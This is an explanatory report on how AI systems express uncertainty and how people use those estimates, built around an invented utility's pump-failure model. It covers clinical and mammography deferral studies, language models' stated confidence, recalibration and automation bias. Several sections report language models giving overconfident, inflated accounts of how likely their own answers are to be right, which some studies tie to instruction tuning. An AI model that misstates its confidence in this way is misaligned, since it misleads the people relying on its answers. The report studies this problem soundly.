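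A flag can also work better for some outputs than for others. Borden and colleagues used conformal prediction to detect false outlines, where a model had outlined an organ on a CT scan but the reference had none. As they raised the required confidence step by step, removing uncertain pixels each time, false outlines tended to change faster than real ones. A flag based on this pattern caught 324 of 448 false outlines of the left lung but only 136 of 237 of the heart. It also wrongly flagged 130 real outlines of the left lung and 94 of the heart. They set the cut-offs using the same scans, so the flag may do worse on new ones.

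### When the system gives no answer

Some systems withhold a doubtful estimate, which researchers call abstention. This is called deferral if the system passes the case to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that a system may instead use a default ranking or withhold an automated action. Staff need to know which of these their system does. If the utility's software dropped pumps with broken sensors from the list, planners would probably assume those pumps were safe.

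The Dutch screening study tested deferral on past mammograms from 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women. According to The ASCO Post, a cancer newspaper, the AI's decision stood when the AI was certain, and two radiologists' readings decided the rest. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that this arrangement would have cut radiologists' workload by 38%, with similar rates of recall and cancer detection.

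People can also pass the cases they are unsure about to the AI. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) had four junior radiologists mark their uncertain cases, then let the AI decide those. The share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 87.3% when the radiologists read unaided to 91.1%. The share of cancers detected rose from 67.3% to 70.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

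A test on past cases can't show how people will behave when they know the AI was unsure, so the testers have to assume that people will decide just as they would have without any AI.

### Trust and better decisions

Many experiments on this question measure trust. Duan and colleagues asked nine physicians to assess AI outlines on 30 scans, half of them shown with a coloured map of the uncertain areas. With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The physicians also rated the outlines' quality higher, although the map did not improve them. The experiment didn't measure whether physicians corrected more errors.

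Pharmacists showed a similar pattern in a small study of software that identifies pills. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* reports that pharmacists who saw a plot of the software's uncertainty trusted it more by the end. Their average trust over the whole experiment was 77, compared with 70 for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. Higher trust overall doesn't prove that decisions improved, because a good flag should raise trust in right answers and lower it in wrong ones.

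*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. This suggests that varying the length of the list with the model's uncertainty helps. The trial doesn't show that a list is better than a calibrated probability for each answer.

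Abstention can also change how people treat later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 members of the public eight financial decisions. The AI withheld its advice from some participants on two of the first six decisions, then gave everyone sound advice on the last two. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, those who had experienced abstention accepted this later advice 53% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had always received advice. For everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower after abstention (68% against 73%), a difference that could be chance. An exploratory analysis suggested that the first group's final answers improved too. The AI abstained at random, so the experiment measured how people react to missing advice, not any benefit from filtering out bad advice.

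The most direct evidence about professionals comes from Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with an AI system. For 134 of them, chosen at random, the system hid its wrong predictions behind the message "the model defers to you". The other 125 saw every prediction. These were the results for the conditions with a wrong or hidden prediction:

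| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding wrong predictions removed nearly all of the increase in unneeded treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it was not. Or the conditions with a visible prediction may have been easier to keep in mind.

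Experience with decision-support tools may help clinicians handle deferral. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, the rate of missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, so experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

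A real system would probably do worse than the one in this experiment. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, whereas a real flag would miss some errors and leave them on the screen.

At the utility, a planner who sees a blank instead of a percentage could make the same mistake as these clinicians and assume the pump is fine. A message such as "Sensor offline since Monday, failure risk unknown" would give the reason and make clear that the risk could be high, but the utility would still need to test whether planners act on it.

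## Confidence stated by language models

Instead of using the failure model, a planner at the invented utility could paste a pump's maintenance log into a chatbot and ask how likely the pump is to fail within 30 days. The chatbot might reply "about 70%". Researchers call this kind of figure verbalized confidence because the language model behind the chatbot writes it as part of its answer. It looks like an estimate from the failure model, but it comes from a different process.

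### Where the number comes from

The utility's failure model was fitted to past outcomes. A language model instead produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token and picks one, and it produces the digits of a percentage in the same way. Its training covers a lot about pumps and how people write percentages. But unless someone has also trained it on outcomes, there is no reason to expect that pumps it gives a 70% chance of failure will fail 70% of the time.

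The confidence a model states isn't arbitrary, though, and the doubt is mainly about its scale. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) cites research suggesting that stated confidence reflects a richer internal assessment of the answer than the token probabilities do.

In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of number on intensive care records. They asked GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to write down each patient's risk. For death in hospital, it ranked patients nearly as well as GRU-D, a neural network fitted to such records (AUROC 0.84 against 0.87). For sepsis within six hours, it did much worse (0.72 against 0.90). Only 4% of these patients developed sepsis, the same base rate as the utility's pump failures. GPT-5.1's figures missed the observed rates by 16 percentage points on average, and most of that error has to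 be overstatement because sepsis was so rare.

The researchers then trained a much smaller language model on the recorded outcomes. Its average error on sepsis was 4 points and its AUROC was 0.89. So a language model can produce good risk estimates, but someone has to train it on outcomes first.

### Token probabilities and repeated answers

There are two other ways to get a probability from a language model. The first is to ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probabilities the model computed for those two tokens. If "yes" had 0.30 and "no" had 0.10, the estimate is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. The second is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. Models pick tokens partly at random, so their answers can vary. Jang and colleagues show two replies from one model about the same patient. One lists only signs of decline and predicts death, while the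 other lists only signs of recovery and predicts survival.

Token probabilities are much finer-grained than written figures. When Jang and colleagues asked an open model, gpt-oss-120b, for estimates on 3,228 patients, seven figures made up 75% of its written estimates, which left many patients tied. Its token probabilities took 1,375 different values.

But token probabilities stop being useful if the model reasons before it answers. By the time it gets to "yes" or "no", it has often already written its conclusion, which almost determines the next token. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b never gave its chosen answer a probability below 99.98%.

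Many firms can't get token probabilities. According to Hsiao, Anthropic has never supplied them for its Claude models, and Google stopped supplying them for Gemini with version 3.1 Pro. Asking a model the same question repeatedly needs no special access, but it costs more. In Jang and colleagues' test, repeated answers ranked patients better than a single written figure only at around 30 answers per patient.

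It isn't clear which method is best in general. Earlier studies mostly favoured token probabilities, but Hsiao found that written confidence had become the better signal for recent GPT models judging the quality of summaries. A firm that can get both should compare them on its own cases.

### Too sure on hard questions, too cautious on easy ones

Most research measures how confident a model is that its own answer is right, which is slightly different from estimating how likely a pump is to fail. This research is still the best evidence on whether these models can quantify their uncertainty.

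*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, where they got 59% right, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia.

The LifeEval test is designed to separate difficulty from subject matter. Each question gives the model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%.

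Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard–easy effect. Confidence falls as questions get harder, but by too little. Between the easiest and hardest versions of LifeEval, the true probability fell by 82 percentage points and the stated probability by only 46. This is a problem for staff because they are most likely to consult a chatbot about the cases that puzzle them. If the utility asks a chatbot only about the strange pumps, the utility should expect overconfident answers.

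Models that reason at length before answering gave far more accurate confidence estimates on LifeEval. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5%, against a true probability of 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. However, the difficulty of a LifeEval question is clear from its wording, since "within one year" is obviously harder than "within 20", whereas a maintenance log contains no such cue.

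ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times over. Some questions needed exact arithmetic or the exact wording of a novel. Others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always said 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, even though every model got more than half the questions right.

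The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76.0% correctly but had a very slightly better Brier score, though both scores round to 0.103. The contrast is clearer between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were both right about 69% of the time. Gemini's stated confidence was off by 20 points on average and Claude's by 10.

Two models can state the same confidence and differ in accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a chart-reading quiz in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its average stated confidence was only 89%.

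Some of a model's overconfidence depends on whether an answer is presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers to exam questions both as the model's own reply and as a message from the user. The models' written confidence percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own. Staff could paste a model's answer into a new chat as if it were theirs and ask how likely it is to be right. In the experiment, presenting answers as the user's reduced the error but didn't remove it.

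The same researchers traced most of the problem to instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. It made the models more accurate but their confidence less reliable. Michael and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident ones.

### Sorting cases with a figure that is wrong

Badly calibrated probabilities can still rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each, then spent almost three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. For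 the other 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%).

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

These figures were less accurate as probabilities than answering 50% every time, with a Brier score of 0.351 compared with 0.25. They had some value as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 (24%) of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of 75% or more, and 5 (7%) of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would do well to start with those 17, but would be wrong to expect to solve 13 of them, as a 75% success rate would imply.

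The test probably exaggerates the model's usual overconfidence. The model chose its own problems, and anyone who picks the cases with the highest estimates will pick many that they have overestimated. The ranking result is also rough, because it depends on nine successes and some of those problems were closely related.

These results suggest that staff may be able to use a language model's figure to decide which cases to look at first, but should not apply a threshold to it until they have checked it against outcomes. This rule can be too generous. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, on trivia. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of the questions but got 57% right. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, so sorting the questions by it would have been little better than shuffling them. A firm therefore needs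 to test the ranking as well as the probabilities. The rule can also be too strict, as the reasoning models' results on LifeEval show.

### What a firm's own record can repair

Suppose the utility had also asked a chatbot for a figure for every pump during its silent trial. It now has 6,000 of these figures to compare with the year's 240 failures. These are invented results, in four groups:

| Chatbot's figure | Estimates | Failures | Failure rate |
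|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 70 | 3.5% |
| 40% | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| 70% | 200 | 60 | 30% |

Every figure is too high, but the figures are in the right order. If planners applied their 15% threshold to the raw figures, they would send crews to 250 pumps a month, half the fleet. Recalibration replaces each figure with the rate in the record, so 70% becomes 30% and 40% becomes 10%. Only the top group, about 17 pumps a month, then passes the threshold.

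Errors like this seem to be common. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on 31 datasets, from social surveys to medicine, using token probabilities. Often the estimates for a given task, even when they ranked cases well, were consistently too high or consistently too low, which is the easiest kind of error to correct.

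Recalibration can't improve a weak ranking or break ties between pumps at 70%. In the invented record, visiting the top group would catch only 25% of failures. Adding the 40% group would raise that to 58%, but crews would have to make 83 visits a month. The utility's own model catches 70% with 40 visits.

Recalibration also needs many cases. A mathematician who used the conjecture study to recalibrate would replace a stated confidence of 80–89% with 38% based on only eight problems, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 14% to 69%.

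The record of a model's calibration goes out of date when a new version is released, and a correction that suited the old version could make the new one's estimates worse. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the average calibration error of Claude Opus was 12 points in version 4.1, 14 in version 4.5 and 7 in version 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was off by 34 points, compared with 19 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

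Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Hsiao warned the model in the prompt that it had been overconfident in the past, and told it to argue both sides before deciding. This cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's average error from 8.9 to 3.8 points in a test of whether texts were faithful to their sources. The same changes made older models' judgements less accurate. The utility should therefore keep the exact prompt and model version with its record, and ask its supplier to announce any change.

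A new kind of task also needs a new record, even if the data look familiar. Ren and colleagues had the models predict different columns of the same dataset, and the quality of the ranking varied widely. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation. A chatbot that predicts pump failures well from maintenance logs may predict leaks poorly from the same logs.

Because of the hard–easy effect, a correction learned from hard cases lowers the figures, but figures for easy cases may need to go up. If the utility built its record on its most troublesome pumps and applied the resulting correction to the whole fleet, it could lower figures that should be raised.

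The utility can replace a record without waiting another year if it has kept the logs as they stood on each prediction date. It can run those logs through the new version and compare the answers with known failures. For a new task, it can do this only if somebody recorded the relevant outcomes.

### What readers take from the answer

Chatbots often give no confidence figure unless asked, so readers have to judge from the wording how far to trust an answer. In experiments for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 Americans read answers and explanations from three older models and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, and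 they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. But when Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" to match the model's token probabilities, readers judged more accurately how likely the model's answers were to be correct. Their own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate, probably because few of them knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, though an experienced planner might.

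The utility might also want a chatbot to put its model's 22% into a sentence for the crew. This can bring back the problem with words such as "likely". Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, had nine language models choose words to describe another model's probabilities, and concluded that they were not yet reliable enough to do this on their own. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank such words much as people do but attach inflated probabilities to them. If the chatbot writes the sentence, it should include the 22%.

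## How people respond to the probabilities they are shown

A calibrated probability can still lead to a bad decision if the reader gives it too much or too little weight. Most of the evidence comes from students, online volunteers and trainee doctors working on games or invented cases, so it is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does at work.

### Small risks feel larger and large risks smaller

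The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that when people choose between gambles, they tend to give low probabilities too much weight and high probabilities too little. Their prospect theory describes this with a curve:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it gets in the decision, and γ (gamma) controls how far the two differ. If γ is 1, they are equal. Rieger and colleagues (2017) estimated γ at 0.71 for Americans in an international survey.

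Take a stated 85%. Raising 0.85 and 0.15 to the power 0.71 gives 0.891 and 0.260, which add up to 1.151. Raising that total to the power 1/0.71 gives 1.219, and 0.891 divided by 1.219 is 0.73. So a stated 85% feels like about 73%. The same calculation gives these weights:

| Stated probability | Feels like |
|---|---|
| 4% | 9% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 15% | 21% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 85% | 73% |

The felt and stated probabilities match at just under 40%. At the invented utility, where most pumps have a low risk, a planner who acts on feeling would send out too many crews, because a pump at 9% would feel like one at the 15% alert cut-off. But the same planner would tend to act too late when a response, such as replacing a pump, makes sense only at a high probability.

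The curve describes choices rather than beliefs. A planner can know that 85% means 85 in 100 and still act as if it meant 73. The curve is an average, so it will fit some people's choices badly. A written rule reduces the problem, because a planner who only has to check whether 14% is below 15% doesn't have to judge how large either number feels.

### Changing the number to suit the reader

If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, a display could show 90% whenever the true probability is 80%. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*. With γ at 0.71, a full correction would show a true 85% as about 94% and a true 10% as about 4.5%. The approximate formula they used raises high probabilities more, showing a true 85% as about 98%.

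American workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk took part in two experiments. In the first, 150 people each saw 20 rain forecasts. For each one, they rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and then learned whether it had rained. In the second, 175 people played the part of loan officers. They rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, saw a model's estimate of the probability of repayment, and could then change their rating. They earned up to 10 cents for each good decision and lost up to 10 cents for each bad one.

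Each participant saw one of five versions of the probability:

- the model's raw figure
- the calibrated figure
- the calibrated figure, adjusted for probability weighting
- the raw figure, adjusted in the same way
- calibrated and adjusted figures paired with random outcomes, so that they predicted nothing

Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's ratings followed the figures. Calibration plus the adjustment produced the highest correlation in both tasks, although in the loan task its lead over the adjusted raw figures could be due to chance. People's stated trust in the model hardly varied, except that it was lowest for the figures with random outcomes.

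This is weak evidence against calibration. The raw figures were off by only about 9 percentage points on average for rain and 6 for loans, so there was little for calibration to fix. Correlation is also a poor measure of whether people decided well. Someone whose ratings rise and fall with the forecasts gets a high correlation even if every forecast is twice as high as it should be. The bonuses in the loan task would have measured decision quality more directly.

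The adjustment also pushes figures towards 0% and 100%, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation by itself. Nizri and colleagues included the random outcomes to check that the displayed figures alone didn't explain the rise, and the correlation was lower with random outcomes. But those participants could see after every case that the figures were useless, so they had good reason to ignore them. The comparison therefore can't rule out an effect of the wider spread.

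A more practical objection is that the adjusted figure is no longer the true probability. At the utility, a pump with a 15% risk would appear as about 8.5%, and only pumps with a true risk of about 21% or more would appear as 15% or higher. If planners kept their 15% rule, they would miss every pump with a true risk between 15% and about 21%. They also couldn't add up the displayed figures to estimate how many failures to expect. A utility would do better to show the true figure and print the recommended action beside it.

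### When the planner's judgement and the estimate clash

Staff usually have their own opinion about a case before they see the AI's estimate. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that it can be impossible to combine that opinion sensibly with the estimate, even if the estimate is perfectly calibrated.

Their proof includes a small example that translates easily to pumps. Suppose a planner rates each pump as a low, medium or high worry before seeing the model's estimate. These are 600 invented past cases:

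| Model's estimate | Planner's worry | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | Low | 4 of 100 |
| 14% | Medium | 4 of 100 |
| 14% | High | 34 of 100 |
| 19% | Medium | 34 of 100 |
| 19% | High | 4 of 100 |
| 34% | High | 34 of 100 |

The model is perfectly calibrated. For example, of the 200 pumps it gave a 19% chance of failing, 38 (19%) failed. The planner's worry is also a good guide. The failure rate was 4% when worry was low, 19% when it was medium and 24% when it was high.

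Using both worry and the model's estimate can lead the planner to visit the wrong pumps. To visit only the pumps with an actual risk above 15%, the planner would have to visit the medium-worry pumps at 19% and skip the high-worry pumps with the same estimate, which would seem absurd. A planner who acts more readily when either worry or the estimate is higher will either make 100 visits to high-worry pumps and find only four failures, or skip the medium-worry pumps, a third of which fail. This could happen if the pumps that worried the planner at 19% were merely noisy from a loose cover, while the quiet ones had leaking seals that the model couldn't detect.

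Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's estimates aligned with its user if one group of cases has a lower event rate than another only when the user's confidence or the AI's estimate is also lower for that group. With aligned estimates, the best decision rule can be one that a sensible person would follow.

They propose recalibrating the model separately for each level of the user's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the model would show 34% instead of 19% for the medium-worry pumps, and 4% for the high-worry ones. The utility would have to record each planner's opinion before showing the estimate, and it would need enough past cases at every confidence level.

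Researchers compared their theory that people do better with AI advice when alignment is better with 15,063 judgements by 471 Americans. The judgements covered four tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and identifying a city from a photograph. With AI advice, people did better than on their own at all four tasks, but better than the AI alone only at identifying cities, the task with the best alignment. That fits the theory, but the tasks differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that alignment was the cause.

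### The card game

For a more direct test, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, recruited 703 people to play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, the player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the whole pile, and stated the probability that it was red. The player then saw the AI's probability and could revise the guess. Players won a point for each correct final guess, lost one for each wrong final guess, and received 12 pence per point at the end.

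The researchers built the piles so that the AI's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, and controlled alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the least aligned group, when a pile had more red cards than the AI's figure implied, players tended to see too few of them, so their own impressions misled them in the cases where they could have corrected the AI. Players in two better-aligned groups saw either a fair sample or one that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's figure.

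When their first guess was the less common colour in the pile, players in the better-aligned groups switched to the more common colour more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

Alignment may not explain the whole difference, because the groups saw different cards. In the least aligned group, the cards agreed with the AI more often, so its advice had fewer chances to change a bad guess. A player who used both probabilities consistently could have scored almost equally well in every group, so the theoretical limit on such a player's score explains little of the gap.

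A fourth group offers a cleaner comparison because its players saw the same kind of misleading cards as the least aligned group, but with AI figures that the researchers had realigned using data from 302 other players. The realignment improved final guesses by only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence for an improvement after a bad first guess was weak. Multicalibration may help more with finer adjustments or more data.

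Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, ask how alignment affects how quickly people learn when to trust an AI. In the card game, the AI used 13 figures and the researchers sorted players' confidence into four levels. Without alignment, a player might have to learn the right response to each of the 52 combinations, whereas with perfect alignment the player needs only four cut-offs, one for each confidence level.

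The paper measures losses during learning as regret, the total shortfall from the best possible decisions. Let H be the number of human confidence levels, B the number of different figures the AI uses, and T the number of decisions. Without alignment, regret in the worst case grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a learner can keep regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), regardless of B.

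These results assume that the learner always finds out what happened. A loan officer who refuses an application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, and a planner who repairs a pump never learns whether it would have failed. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the theory by running learning algorithms on recorded human judgements, so it is still unclear whether people would learn faster.

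### Confidence without accuracy

An AI's confidence can also change how confident people are in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) explores this effect. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's average confidence and stayed there. Most participants were overconfident at the start, and their calibration got worse.

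The 2026 paper shows that the influence can also help. In its experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, before and after practising with an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw calibrated probabilities, often close to 0% or 100%, and the rest saw only the AI's verdicts.

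Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated when they later worked without the AI. Their average calibration error fell by about 5 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups, from about 70%. People seem mainly to have learned from the cautious display to give less extreme answers, which suited their limited skill. The experiment measured people's later judgements without the AI, so it doesn't justify showing overcautious figures to a utility's planners.

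Explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to choose the missing part of a pattern. Participants answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation:

| | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
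|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy but not confidence, and the explanation did the reverse.

But explanations helped in another of their experiments, in which 80 people answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right. Those who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5% right, while those who saw probabilities instead of an explanation got 47.0%. Readers can probably check a written argument more easily than a claim about an abstract pattern. Even so, people who saw these explanations corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. At the utility, "vibration has doubled since Monday" would be a useful explanation because the planner can check the readings.

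A probability is little help if it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. When the players and an AI disagreed, relying on the AI's stated confidence was little better than tossing a coin. Agreement from an AI could also mislead the players. When one of a team's two AI systems backed the players' wrong answer, the team failed to accept the other's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

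### Following a wrong estimate

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much. It helps explain why hospital clinicians in a study by Jabbour and colleagues made worse treatment decisions when they saw wrong AI predictions than when they saw none.

Training seems to offer some protection. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk", which was deliberately wrong in about half of the cases a resident saw. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging. They chose the correct next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening,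 in these shares of cases:

| | Right AI estimate | Wrong AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The most dangerous errors involved cancers whose risk the AI underestimated. Early-stage residents chose the correct next step in 92% of malignant cases when the AI's estimate was right and in 48% when it was wrong.

The residents often doubted the AI's wrong estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, early-stage residents typically rated their confidence in a wrong estimate at 3, and advanced residents at 1. But even when residents classified a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they followed the AI in choosing the wrong next step 19.4% of the time.

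The study had no group without AI, so some of the early-stage residents' 32-point gap may have arisen because the right estimates helped them, rather than because the wrong ones harmed them. The wrong estimates also differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. Advanced residents might have more trouble noticing smaller errors, or errors from a system that is nearly always right. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues cite an earlier study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of experience, but most among the least experienced.

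A common recommendation is that doctors write down their own decision before they see the AI's. This takes extra time and won't stop people from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but it makes such changes visible. It would also give a utility the record of planners' opinions that it needs to test alignment.

### When most alerts are false

Staff can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the system. In a typical month, 26 of the utility's 40 alerts are false, and crews who keep finding healthy pumps may stop taking the alerts seriously. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

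Many people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 students do a demanding task while alarms went off, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so went to an extreme, such as answering every alarm.

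Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are right is a poor strategy if all the alarms look alike. Suppose the utility's planners know only that 35% of their 40 alerts are right, so they send crews to 14 of them. The crews will find about 5 of the 14 failing pumps. Since every alert has the same 35% chance of being right, the planners should answer all 40 if that chance justifies a visit and none if it doesn't. Answering some at random is never better than choosing the better of those two options.

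The students may have had a better reason not to respond to every alarm, because each response took attention away from their main task. Responding to only some alarms also makes sense if people can tell which ones are likely to be real, for instance by checking the pump's vibration readings before they send a crew.

Safety plans can go wrong if they ignore this behaviour. Atkinson (2015), a consultant to the process industry, observes in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* that safety studies often use a figure of 0.1 for the human response to an alarm without any real justification. That figure assumes people will fail to respond properly to one alarm in ten. Planners who matched their responses to the utility's alerts would ignore almost two in three.

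Showing the probability with each alert would help planners choose which pumps to visit. If the screen shows only a red light, a planner with time for a few visits can't tell a 16% alert from an 85% one.

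## Checking stated probabilities against past outcomes

To find out whether pumps given an "85% probability of failure" fail about 85% of the time, the utility has to compare many past estimates with what happened to the pumps. Published evaluations often skip this step. Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, could confirm a calibration check in only 27 of 172 publications on AI for joint replacement, though more may have included one.

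Buyers will therefore often have to do the check themselves. They can do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet, but they need a log of predictions recorded before anyone knew the outcomes.

### The prediction log

This is one invented entry from the utility's silent trial:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Pump 212 |
| Time of prediction | 1 March, 06:00 |
| Stated probability | 85% |
| Event | Any stoppage that needs an unplanned repair |
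| Deadline | 31 March, 06:00 |
| Model version | 2.1 |
| Low-confidence flag | None |
| Action taken | Routine oil change, 9 March |
| Outcome | Failed, 22 March |

The software should save every item in the log up to and including the flag at the moment of prediction. If staff reconstruct the estimates a year later, they may use a newer version of the model or sensor data corrected after the failure, and the estimates will look more accurate than the ones planners saw. The log should also include the action taken, because a repair can prevent the failure that the model predicted. *Risk Analytics*, a draft textbook (Oliveira, 2026), recommends that organisations also document which cases they excluded and how they treated missing data.

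The utility logs all 500 pumps every month, including those without an alert. A log of alerts alone would show how many were false, but not how many failures the model missed or whether pumps given a 1% risk fail about 1% of the time.

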